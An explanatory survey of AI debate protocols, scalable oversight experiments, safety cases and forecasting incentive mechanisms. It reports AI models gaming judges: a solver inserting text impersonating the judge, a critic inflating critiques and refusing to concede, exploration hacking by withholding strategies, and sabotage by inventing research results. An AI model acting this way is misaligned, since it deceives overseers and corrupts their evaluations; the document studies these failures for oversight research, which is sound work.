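In prover-estimator debate, the judge could skip the random draw and pay the average instead, so nobody would need to trust a random source. This works because each payment is proportional to the sampled result. Nothing else in the debate has to change, because the corrected rules never use a sampled answer again after paying for it.

Without the draw, the judge has to apply the combining rule up to 2^*q* times per round for *q* subclaims, or about a million times for twenty, compared with once when the judge draws. But the estimator already has to state a probability for each of the 2^*q* combinations, and somebody has to add up many of them to find the starting probability for the next round. The draw therefore saves the judge much less work than it seems to when the combining rule is simple, such as counting votes, and saves more when each application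 takes a lot of work.

The draw makes this saving possible but adds noise. When the estimator in the six-studies debate reports 0.6 and then stays consistent, the prover earns 0.1375 on average, but the payment varies with a standard deviation of about 0.13. A developer would need about 160 such debates to measure the average to within 0.01. If the judge paid the average instead of using draws, the payment would be exactly 0.1375 in every debate. When there are only a few subclaims and the combining rule takes little computation, averaging looks like the better choice.

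Doubly-efficient debate can't avoid the draw so easily, because later steps build on definite earlier answers. Once a study is excluded from the caffeine review, every later question is about the studies that remain. Computing the average would require following both possibilities for each study, and 30 doubtful studies would produce 2³⁰, or about a billion, different reviews. The draw picks one of them with the right probability. Nobody can say what a review should conclude from a study that is three-quarters excluded, so the draw also gives the human raters a question they can answer.

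In Li and colleagues' protocol, the draw decides which subclaim to examine, and averaging over all the choices would mean examining every subclaim. The prover must give all its answers before the draw, because if it knew which of 99 papers the opponent would pick, it could tell the truth about that one and lie about others.

### Judges who choose at random what to read

A judge might also try to save reading by checking only a few randomly chosen parts of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that this saves very little when the debaters are all-powerful.

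One way to measure a judge's work is to count how many bits of the question and the debate the judge has to read. If the right answer can depend on any of the question's *n* bits, a judge that doesn't use randomness must read at least log₂ *n* bits, or about 20 for a question of a million bits. Every problem that debate can efficiently decide has a debate in which the judge reads only a fixed multiple of log *n* bits. One debater writes out every step of the calculation, and the judge checks only the step that the other debater disputes, as in doubly-efficient debate when people always agree.

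A judge that chooses at random which bits to read, and may be wrong up to a third of the time, must read at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits for an *n*-bit question. For a million-bit question, that lowers the minimum from about 20 bits to about 17. For each position in the question, the proof finds two versions that differ only at that bit but have opposite answers. It then builds a single debate that fits both versions, in which each debater argues honestly for the version where it is right. The judge can tell the two versions apart only by reading that bit.

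If a judge without randomness reads fewer than log₂ *n* − 3 bits, there are fewer than *n*/8 positions it could ever read, even if each bit determines where it looks next. For the other seven eighths, it gives the same verdict on both versions and is wrong about one of them, so it is wrong at least 7/16 of the time overall. A randomized judge is a mixture of such judges, so it is also wrong at least 7/16 of the time, which is more than a third.

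Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show how to remove the randomness from a judge that already uses it. If such a judge reads *q* bits of a debate in which each side sends *k* bits, there is another debate whose judge uses no randomness and reads fewer than

*q* + log₂(2*k* + *n*) + 10

bits. With *k* and *n* both equal to a million, the judge reads at most about 32 extra bits. The new judge relies on a majority vote among many fixed versions of the old one. It doesn't compute the votes itself, because one debater writes out the count and the other points to any mistake.

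These theorems concern only the judge's reading. The debaters in them use no randomness, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it isn't clear how to define other kinds of randomized debate that would still be convincing. The debaters also have unlimited computing power, so they could never lose to an obfuscated argument.

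## What is known about using these protocols with language models?

The theorems about debate show that good strategies exist, but a developer has to find them by training. Guan and Hou trained small language models to play prover-estimator debate, and neither debater learned to play it well.

### A first attempt

Guan and Hou used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Each debate started from the claim that a particular option was correct. The debaters followed one subclaim down, as in the protocol, to a last claim. A stronger model then judged that claim several times, and the majority verdict counted.

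Both debaters started as copies of a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every batch of debates using the Brier score, treating the stronger model's verdicts as the truth. They updated the prover only after every fifth batch, using its rewards from the debates.

During training, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and its Brier score fluctuated. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, although it was given the passage.

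Under the protocol's reward rule, a prover can avoid every loss by always saying "about right". If Guan and Hou's reward worked the same way, their prover had not learned this simple strategy.

Guan and Hou call the failure structural and attribute it to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and how training changes a model. Their experiment is too weak to establish this. Training barely changed the prover, so the debates never came near the equilibrium that the theorem describes. The game also differed from the one in the theory, because the estimator's reward was a Brier score rather than the negative of the prover's reward. Guan and Hou mention no random draw, give no scores for the two trained baselines they describe, and included no deliberately obfuscated arguments. The models also failed to produce the sensible subclaims and usable probabilities that the theorems assume.

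### Building it with a more capable model

Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend that experiments give the two debaters different jobs. The prover should propose and defend a solution, while the estimator should look for flaws and judge how plausible the evidence is. They also recommend that the estimator state its uncertainty as a number, and that the developer update the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always learns from debates against an estimator that responds to it nearly as well as possible.

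The main example is a model that writes large code changes. In an ordinary recursive debate, a second model reviews the code and claims that some function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes the step that calls a software library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. A person can settle the debate by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

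In prover-estimator debate, the coder divides its case into claims, and the reviewer estimates from the structure of the code how likely each one is to be true, without having to find the faulty function. Suppose the reviewer gives a 60% chance that the library behaves as the coder says. A coder that has checked the installed version can say that 60% is too low and make that claim the focus of the debate. If this is the last round, the judge looks up the version and the coder earns 0.4.

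The coder also needs a stable argument. If the change has twenty parts and all must work, ρ is 20. Suppose the coder instead offers twenty tests, chosen so that a faulty change would fail at least half of them, and its change passes them all. Eleven passes would be enough to show that the change is correct, so ρ falls to 2. But the coder may not be able to find such a set, because code with a bug that appears only for one rare input would pass nearly any ordinary test.

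The developer can get the reviewer's probabilities in two practical ways. The first is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. With 100 samples, an estimate near 90% is typically off by about three percentage points. The second is to read the *token probability*, the probability the model assigns to "yes" as the next word of its answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having both models read an argument step by step and comparing their token probabilities for each claim.

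The corrected protocol also needs a probability for every combination of answers. The reviewer could supply these by answering the subclaims in order, each time seeing one possible set of answers to the earlier ones. Six subclaims would take 63 token probabilities, and multiplying along each sequence of answers would give the probabilities of all 64 combinations.

### Does the reward favour the truth?

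Other recent experiments use simpler debates, in which the rewards depend on how far the debaters convince a judge. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, have a weak judge state a probability for each of two answers, and score each debater by the probability its own answer receives. They then measure how much a debater gains by arguing for the truth:

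log(judge's belief in the true answer when the debater argues for it) − log(judge's belief in the false answer when the debater argues for that).

If the judge believes a truthful debater with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the natural logs of those probabilities differ by about 0.29. When two equal debaters speak at the same time, the judge sees the same transcript whichever side the debater takes, so the two probabilities add up to 1. A judge who believes the truthful debater with probability 0.8 must then believe the lying one with probability 0.2, and the difference in logs rises to 1.39.

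Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school maths problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge, using a Brier score instead of the logarithms. Debate gave the truth a larger advantage than any other method they tested, and stronger debaters made that advantage larger. Consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser, did worse than having the judge answer alone.

These results are relevant to the assumption that the judgement at the end of a debate favours the truth. The experiments didn't test whether a debater can report honest probabilities, because only the judge stated probabilities. The debaters also argued for whichever side the experimenters assigned, and nobody trained them to debate.

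Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained the debaters. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved competition-style maths problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions without knowing the right answers. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. If the judge accepts a solution 75% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.43 for a single vote and 0.15 for the average of eight.

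When the solver trained alone, it learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received the share of votes that the solver lost. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by not having the answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling. This matters more in practice than the higher peak, because a developer without the answers can't tell when to stop training.

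The critic also learned to mislead the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, until Kenton and colleagues penalized critiques that exceeded a word limit. They tested limits of up to 150 words. An estimator would have less opportunity to mislead the judge because it outputs only numbers, but the prover still writes the subclaims and supplies the details that the judge reads.

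Kenton and colleagues also told the critic to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything, because it got a higher reward when the solver lost. An estimator in prover-estimator debate also gets a higher reward when its opponent loses, so it will probably stop following an instruction to be calibrated unless calibration increases its reward.

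### Does the opponent have to keep learning?

The soundness theorem requires an estimator fitted to the particular prover it is used against. Evidence is mixed on whether this matters in practice. The research group Arcadia Alignment (2026) imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and letting each debater pick the ones that did best with the judge. A full set for one question took about 52,500 calls to the debating model and cost around $500. The judge's score was a token probability.

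Adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate. Letting the critic pick its most effective critiques had no further measurable effect. But the experiment could have missed a small benefit, because it had only 28 questions and the measurements became noisier as the critic became more selective.

Kenton and colleagues, however, found in preliminary runs that training the solver with a fixed critic did no better than training the solver alone, and concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver. The two findings may be compatible, because a solver that trains for a long time can discover a fixed critic's blind spots, while picking the best of a few dozen answers leaves the model unchanged.

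Kenton and colleagues split each batch about evenly between solver and critic, so they didn't test the advice to update the opponent more often. When they matched each debater against earlier and later versions of the other, the win rates were fairly stable after about 40% of training. They saw no clear sign that the debaters were cycling through the same strategies. Training can apparently stabilize, but these results don't show that it reached the equilibrium the theory needs.

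### Does the estimator know enough?

Irving's defence of prover-estimator debate assumes that the estimator knows whatever the prover knows. A critic's knowledge also mattered in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, without training any model. The critic began by stating whether it agreed with the proposed answer.

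With three of the five pairs, the judge sorted right answers from wrong ones better after a debate than after hearing only the proposer. The gain was 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives right and wrong answers equal weight, and came mainly from accepting fewer wrong answers. Debate made no difference with the other two pairs, in which the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing a wrong answer. The judge also checked the solution far less often once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's opinion as testimony. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

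Questions with known answers can be used to train the opponent to recognize errors separately from training it to persuade. Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for classifying a fixed set of solutions correctly, and it learned to do so accurately. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. So the model could learn to recognize errors but had trouble convincing the judge of them. The estimator in prover-estimator debate doesn't have to persuade anyone, so recognizing errors matters more there.

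Guan and Hou recommend first training the estimator in this way on a curated set of subclaims until its probabilities are calibrated. But the soundness theorem requires good probabilities for obfuscated subclaims, for which nobody has the answers, so calibration on checkable questions would have to carry over to them.

### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who described the obfuscation problem in 2020, praised the mathematics of the 2025 paper. But in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, she wrote that the paper should not be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts.

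Barnes saw two reasons for hope, neither of which the theorem establishes. The first is that the problem may be rare in practice. Her recipe for obfuscating any claim might not work on real debaters, or debaters might usually have a short, stable argument for whatever they know. She thought it was easy to find counterexamples to the latter possibility, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without any translated examples. But she acknowledged that these might be unusual, and that the people in her own experiments might have found more stable arguments with better tactics.

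The second hope is for a protocol that can detect whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. Someone who understands prime numbers can quickly reject a false step in a proof about a primality test, but can't say which interval contains a factor of a large number. Such a protocol could make it possible to trust long, delicate arguments when the debaters would be able to find any flaw.

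Irving agreed with Barnes. He said that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscation, and he wanted more studies with people and data sets built to provoke the problem. According to the summary, the paper "does not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice".

Jacob Pfau, who has co-written other work with Irving, was less ready to agree. He suggested that most people who knew about the obfuscation problem had not realized that it could be limited to completeness, and that the result should change their minds. Pfau is right that a proof of soundness is news to anyone who thought obfuscation made debate unsafe. But the proof does not answer Barnes's question of how many true claims the protocol can reward.

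Barnes pointed out that the original definition of stability excluded any argument in which errors accumulate. The protocol as corrected in 2026 accepts such arguments, though the reward is smaller. But it no longer has the voting method, which was the general way to turn independent evidence into a stable argument.

Pfau proposed a way to measure how often stable arguments exist. The debaters see a textbook's proof of one theorem and argue about whether it uses another theorem, while the judge can't see the proof. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also valid, so the honest debater has to argue from what makes a proof natural. It isn't obvious what independent evidence about naturalness would look like.

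Barnes also wanted experiments to aim for very high reliability instead of a statistically significant gain over a baseline. The solver of Kenton and colleagues falls far short of that reliability, getting a quarter of its problems wrong even at its best.

### When the judge is wrong

Irving mentions AI systems that do safety research as an example of where biased judges could do harm. Many organizations plan to supervise these systems with methods of this kind. Judges would have to assess new safety schemes, and people like to believe that a new scheme might work.

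The payments in prover-estimator debate can be used to calculate how a judge's mistakes spread. These figures are calculated from the rules and don't come from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. In the debate about fertilizer, exactly four of six studies support the right answer, and all four are needed. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 10% of supporting studies, and neither debater can predict which. The estimator can then give each supporting study a probability of 0.9 and the main claim 0.6. These probabilities are consistent with each other and with the judge's verdicts on average, so the prover can't profit from them. The judge's mistakes therefore reduce an honest prover's earnings from 0.0625 to 0.0375.

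If the judge wrongly rejects 15% of supporting studies, the estimator can open with 0.4. An honest prover then earns an average reward of 0.025, while a prover that gives the wrong answer earns 0.0375. Lying earns a higher average reward when the judge rejects more than one supporting study in eight. If the mistakes are independent, the developer can reduce a 15% error rate to less than 3% by putting each final question to five judges and taking the majority answer, though any bias that all the judges share would remain.

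Wrong verdicts can also mislead debaters while they are still learning. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simple model. Questions arrive one at a time. One debater answers yes or no, both argue, and the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict. The debaters know only that the judge follows some rule from a known list. They are never told the true answers, so they can learn only from the verdicts.

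Let *d* be the smallest limit on wrong answers that cooperating debaters can guarantee without randomizing when the judge always follows the rule. Lechner and colleagues prove that when *k* verdicts break the rule, in some cases every learner gives at least a constant times *kd* wrong answers. They also give a randomized method for cooperating debaters that gives at most 16*kd* wrong answers on average. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is shown the correct answer after each attempt, *k* false corrections cause only slightly more than *k* mistakes when *k* is large.

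One of their examples shows why debate is more fragile. The right answer is the same for every question, either always yes or always no. Each question allows four debates, three of which lead to the right verdict and one to the wrong one. Debaters who vary their arguments at random see mostly right verdicts and can learn the answer with fewer than nine mistakes on average.

Now suppose that the misleading debate is a random one each time, and that in a third of the rounds the verdict is wrong whatever the debaters say. In the other rounds it is still wrong a quarter of the time. The total share of wrong verdicts is

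1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2,

so the verdicts contain no information. Over 3*k* rounds, *k* corrupted rounds lead to about 1.5*k* wrong answers. The judge was already easy to mislead with a bad debate, so a moderate amount of extra error made the verdicts useless.

Unlike prover-estimator debate, this model has no estimator, no probabilities and no growing stakes, and it doesn't limit the debaters' computing power. The *kd* result concerns the worst cases, so it doesn't predict how many errors would occur in a real training run. But the equilibrium theorem for prover-estimator debate assumes that the judge is always right, so it doesn't establish how many wrong verdicts training can tolerate.

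Lechner and colleagues also question whether the debaters should be opponents. In another of their examples, opposed debaters who each minimize their own regret can be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

### Where the protocol fits in a safety case

A *safety case* sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system for a given purpose. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI system that does AI research inside a company. The system works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection, and sends back something like a research paper. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by inventing results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

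1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays that well gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. The error rate stays low while the system is in use.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

Prover-estimator debate mainly supports the second claim. In Buhl and colleagues' outline, the theorem is meant to show that a debate along one path gives nearly the same answer as asking human judges about every small claim. The developer must argue separately that asking about every claim would give the right answer, which requires judges without serious biases and conclusions that don't change because of small errors. The proof that a small enough estimator exists also helps with the first claim, because training can't find good debaters if none exist.

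One problem for the first claim is *exploration hacking*, in which a model deliberately avoids a high-reward strategy so that training doesn't reinforce it. For example, a prover might never try an honest argument that it doesn't want people to see. Buhl and colleagues ask for evidence that the model isn't passing up much reward, but say that nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence of this. One of their ideas is to sample a trusted model many times and use its best attempts to estimate how much reward was available.

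The small rewards in prover-estimator debate make it harder to confirm that the prover is close to the best reward it could get. With ρ = 4, five divisions and ε = 0.01, the developer would have to confirm that the prover is within 0.0000024 of that reward.

For the third claim, Buhl and colleagues propose continuing debate training while the system is in use. The fourth depends on choosing work in which a few mistakes do little damage, since the guarantee covers only the average error rate. They would also run repeated debates on each finished paper and use it only if every debate came out in its favour.

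The protocol itself has two weaknesses. First, a prover might use one term in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim wouldn't notice. Buhl and colleagues say that questioning debaters about their earlier statements would prevent this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include such questioning. Second, under the published rules, the prover answers yes or no even when a question has no stable argument, though its expected reward is low. Buhl and colleagues write that the protocol returns no answer in these cases, but a developer would need an additional rule for deciding which answers to discard, and the reward from a single debate is too noisy to serve as one.

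## Can these mechanisms produce trustworthy forecasts?

A debate ends with a question that a person can answer today, but nobody can check the outcome of a forecast yet. How much this matters depends on when the outcome becomes known and whether the forecast changes what people do in the meantime.

### When the event resolves soon

If the outcome will be known within weeks, the forecast can be scored directly against it. The outcome works like a trusted random draw because forecasters can't see it in advance and usually can't influence it. One way to score the forecast is the Brier score, which forecasters normally state as an error, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. A debate can improve the forecast beforehand but plays no part in the scoring.

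The evidence that debate improves forecasts is weak. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three models answer 202 questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. The models then read each other's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro formed a group and had the same information, the second round reduced their log loss, a measure of error, from 0.501 to 0.481. Groups of three copies of one model got slightly worse, though not significantly. Calibration showed no clear change in any group. The improvement has a p-value of 0.017, but Schneider and Schramm did not correct for testing four set-ups. A standard correction would raise the p-value to 0.068, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

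Prover-estimator debate may also use two copies of one model. But the copies in this experiment had no reward for exposing each other's mistakes, so their results are weak evidence about a debate between opponents.

Copies of a model may also gain little from debating because they have read the same things. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.4 mini on 250 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 231 from the FutureX benchmark. Three copies that debated after reading the same documents had Brier scores of 0.182 on Polymarket and 0.243 on FutureX. They would have done better, scoring 0.178 and 0.229, by giving every question in a set the same probability, equal to the share of that set that turned out "yes". Nobody knew those shares in advance, but the debaters had up to 20 documents per question.

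The scores improved to 0.165 and 0.221 when each copy had some documents the others couldn't see and the copies exchanged arguments and sources but no probabilities. On the Polymarket questions, hiding the probabilities produced this improvement even when every copy read all the documents. On FutureX, hiding them barely helped, and most of the improvement came from the private documents.

Agreement after a long discussion is also poor evidence that the answer is right. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), which used questions with known answers, three agents that had debated for twelve rounds were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reflected instead of debating.

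Training on resolved events has had clearer results. In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), the forecasting company Mantic trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on about 10,000 questions whose answers became known after the model's training data ended, using the Brier score as the reward. On Metaculus questions, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. This is like raising the probability given to the right answer from 65% to 69% on every question. The trained model scored marginally higher than the best general models in the comparison.

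Afifi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, used more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions to train a smaller model to search the web for its own evidence. The model's calibration improved by 30% to 40%. On 265 questions, it scored 0.254, close to Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, at about 5% of the cost. An earlier model, from *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), had a Brier score of 0.190 and made a 10% return on simulated Polymarket bets.

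In mid-2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* reported that the best models seemed to beat the human crowd on Metaculus but were well behind experts. That autumn, Mantic's system, which at the time used general models without this training, beat the community forecast and most professional forecasters in the Metaculus Cup.

Outcomes make a noisy training signal. An event with a 70% chance does not happen three times in ten, and a model that correctly forecast 70% then gets a poor score. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports better learning from prices in busy prediction markets than from outcomes. But a model trained on prices learns to predict the market, including its mistakes. *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* reports that prices were easier to train on, but notes their biases and describes a switch to real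 outcomes.

These tests also depend on keeping the answers from the model. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), training ended on 25 August 2026, and the Polymarket test questions came from markets that opened on or after 31 August.

### When the forecast decides what people try

When forecasts influence a choice, not all of them can be scored against outcomes. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a project manager who will hire one of two developers. Experts forecast each developer's chance of finishing on time if hired, and the manager pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast. If the manager always hires the developer with the better forecast, there is no outcome to score the other developer's forecast against.

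Suppose the current forecasts are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B, and an expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert reports honestly, B gets the job, and the expert earns nothing because they improved only the forecast for A. If the expert instead says that B has a 65% chance, A gets the job. Under the Brier score, the expert then earns 0.01 on average for correcting A's forecast, and nobody finds out that the figure for B was false. The manager's chance of having the work finished on time is ten percentage points lower.

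The remedy is for the manager to choose at random, giving every option some chance, and to divide the expert's score by the chance π of the option that comes up. Let *s*(*a*) be the score that the expert expects for the forecast about option *a* if the manager tries it. The expert's overall expected score is

Σ πₐ × *s*(*a*)/πₐ = Σ *s*(*a*).

Because π cancels, the expert earns as much on average as if the manager tried every option and scored them all. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, honest reporting maximizes each *s*(*a*) and therefore their sum, so the expert gains nothing by steering the manager's choice.

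Suppose the manager gives A a 5% chance of being chosen and B a 95% chance. If the expert moves A's forecast from 60% to 70%, they would normally gain 0.07 if A finishes on time and lose 0.13 if A is late. With π = 0.05, these amounts grow twentyfold, to 1.40 and 2.60, but they apply only one time in twenty, so the expert's average gain is still 0.01. An expert who understates B's chance of finishing on time as 65% now loses 0.0225 on average, whichever developer the manager favours afterwards.

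Every option needs some chance of being tried. If the manager will never try an option, an expert's expected payment can't depend on beliefs about it, so no rule can make an honest forecast for that option strictly better than a false one. But payments are divided by π, the option's chance of being tried, and grow without limit as π approaches zero, so the manager's budget sets a minimum for π. If the largest payment before division is $100 and the budget is $2,000, each option needs at least a 5% chance.

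The manager must also accept hiring the worse developer one time in twenty. This lowers the overall chance of finishing on time only from 80% to 79.5%, but whenever the draw picks A, the manager must hire A. Chen, Kash and colleagues admit that this is "simply not credible behavior". If the experts expect the manager to redraw until B comes up, the original problem returns.

The result also assumes that the experts care only about their own payments, not about who gets the job. It covers each report separately, so an expert who reports several times might mislead the others first and profit later by correcting them.

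### When the outcome comes late or never

For some questions, such as whether a policy caused a fall in crime, no outcome will ever settle the matter. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose using a late forecast instead:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds some private information and states a probability.
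2. After each forecast, a random draw ends the market with a small probability α.
3. The last forecast becomes the reference. The organizer pays the last *k* forecasters a flat fee, and scores everyone else against the reference.

A forecaster who moves the market from *p* to *q* receives

*r* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)),

where *r* is the last forecast. Moving the market from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the last forecast is 80%, and loses 0.17 if it is 40%. Srinivasan and colleagues chose this formula over scoring everyone against a yes or no drawn from the last forecast, because a draw would only make the payments more variable.

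A rational forecaster who believes 70% expects later information to leave that figure unchanged on average, so 70% is also their best prediction of the last forecast. However, later forecasters will see this forecast, and confident agreement pays more than hesitant agreement, so a forecaster might profit by exaggerating to shift the last forecast. The final *k* forecasters bring enough new information to outweigh that influence. They receive the same fee whatever they say, but the random ending keeps them from knowing that they are among the last *k*.

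If each forecaster has a private yes-or-no clue that is right 70% of the time, the theorem requires a *k* of only 6. With an α of 1%, the market then gets 100 forecasters on average, and each has a 94% chance of being paid by the score instead of the flat fee. If the clues vary more finely, forecasters can exaggerate by smaller amounts, so *k* must be larger. For clues that are about as informative overall, *k* rises by about 53 each time the gap between what the two most similar clues imply shrinks tenfold.

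Srinivasan and colleagues make five assumptions:

- All forecasters are rational, care only about their average payment, and know this about each other.
- They start from the same beliefs about how the clues relate to the truth.
- Different clues lead to different probabilities, so later forecasters can work out what earlier ones knew.
- The clues are independent of each other once the truth is fixed.
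- Every clue carries some minimum amount of information, but none is decisive.

Language models are likely to violate the fourth assumption. If a hundred copies of one model rely on the same misleading article, the last forecast will contain the same mistake as the first, and the market will reward participants for moving towards that mistake.

Honest reporting is also only one possible equilibrium. If everybody repeats the opening probability, they all score zero because nobody improves on it. But if the market opens at 50% and everybody swaps yes and no, they score as well as honest forecasters would.

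Srinivasan and colleagues call experiments the most important next step. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market that settles on its own final price as a bubble without a fundamental value. In one case it discusses, researchers settled markets on scientific replications at the final price because the replications were taking too long. The case doesn't show that such markets work, because the traders had expected real outcomes to decide their payments.

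### Checking forecasts against each other

Researchers can also test a forecast before its outcome is known by comparing it with the same forecaster's answers to related questions. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) uses ten rules of probability for this. One is that the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. Another is that the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B given A, must equal the chance of both A and B.

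One way to measure an inconsistency in forecasts is by the profit a trader could guarantee from it. A forecaster who gives an event 50% and its opposite 60% would lose about one cent for each dollar that funds the market. OpenAI's o1-mini broke the rule that these two probabilities must add up to 100% by at least that much in 58% of tests based on questions from forecasting sites.

Some of these checks predict accuracy well. Across the forecasters tested on those questions, violations of the rule about A and B correlated at 0.92 with the Brier score. For the rule about opposites, the correlation was 0.60 on the same questions and −0.36 on questions drawn from the news. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the check on opposites but fails the one on A and B, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. The correlation arises partly because better models are both more consistent and more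 accurate.

Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions and found no reliable gain in accuracy. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods that removed every measured inconsistency from GPT-5.1's forecasts. Moving the forecasts to a nearby consistent set improved the Brier score by 2.8%, while asking a language model not trained for the task to reconcile them made the score 4% worse.

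Training a model to revise a group of related forecasts after reading the reasoning behind them worked better. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% and removed more than 80% of the inconsistency. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. The training also used real outcomes, so consistency alone can't explain the improvement.

Prover-estimator debate also penalises contradictions, but an opponent chooses which subclaims to test, so the estimator can't prepare for a fixed list of checks. Paleka and colleagues suggest improving their own consistency checks in a similar way, by having an adversary write checks it expects the forecaster to fail. Debate also ends with a comparison with a human judgement, whereas consistency checks compare a forecaster's numbers only with each other.

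*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) bases the whole reward on a person's opinion. One model predicts what the person will think about a question at the end of a discussion. Another writes arguments and is rewarded for changing that prediction. If training succeeds, the first model predicts the view the person would hold once no further argument could change it.

Like a self-resolving market, this mechanism scores a forecast against a late opinion instead of the truth. If the arguments will leave the person 90% sure of a claim that warrants 60% confidence, the first model earns the most by reporting 90%. *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, a 2024 course project by Holmes, showed that open language models could play both roles, but it did not include the training.

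### What a debate can certify about a forecast

Suppose a prover forecasts a 70% chance that a new dam will last fifty years without major repairs, because 14 of 20 similar dams did. A debate can test whether the records support that count and whether the prover's probabilities are consistent with each other. It might end with a judge deciding whether the seventh dam on the list is similar to the new one. If the forecast survives, its stated reasons and probabilities are consistent as far as the opponent could test them, and a judge has accepted the last step.

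The verdict doesn't show that the forecast is calibrated. The same past could lead to two different futures. In one, the climate stays as it was and 70% of such dams last fifty years. In the other, heavier floods reduce the share to 40%. The debaters and the judge can consult only the past, so today's debate and its verdict are the same in both cases, but a forecast of 70% is calibrated only in the first.

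The soundness theorem for prover-estimator debate can't show that a forecast is trustworthy, because it treats the final human judgement as the truth, and a judgement about the future is only an opinion about the evidence so far.

The prover could add the forecaster's track record to the argument, for example by showing that 70% of the one-year forecasts it made at 70% came true. A judge can check that record, but has to assume that the same accuracy extends to fifty-year forecasts. A hundred independent fifty-year forecasts at 70% would be a reasonable test of that assumption, since chance would typically move the share that came true by only about five percentage points, but the results would take fifty years to arrive.
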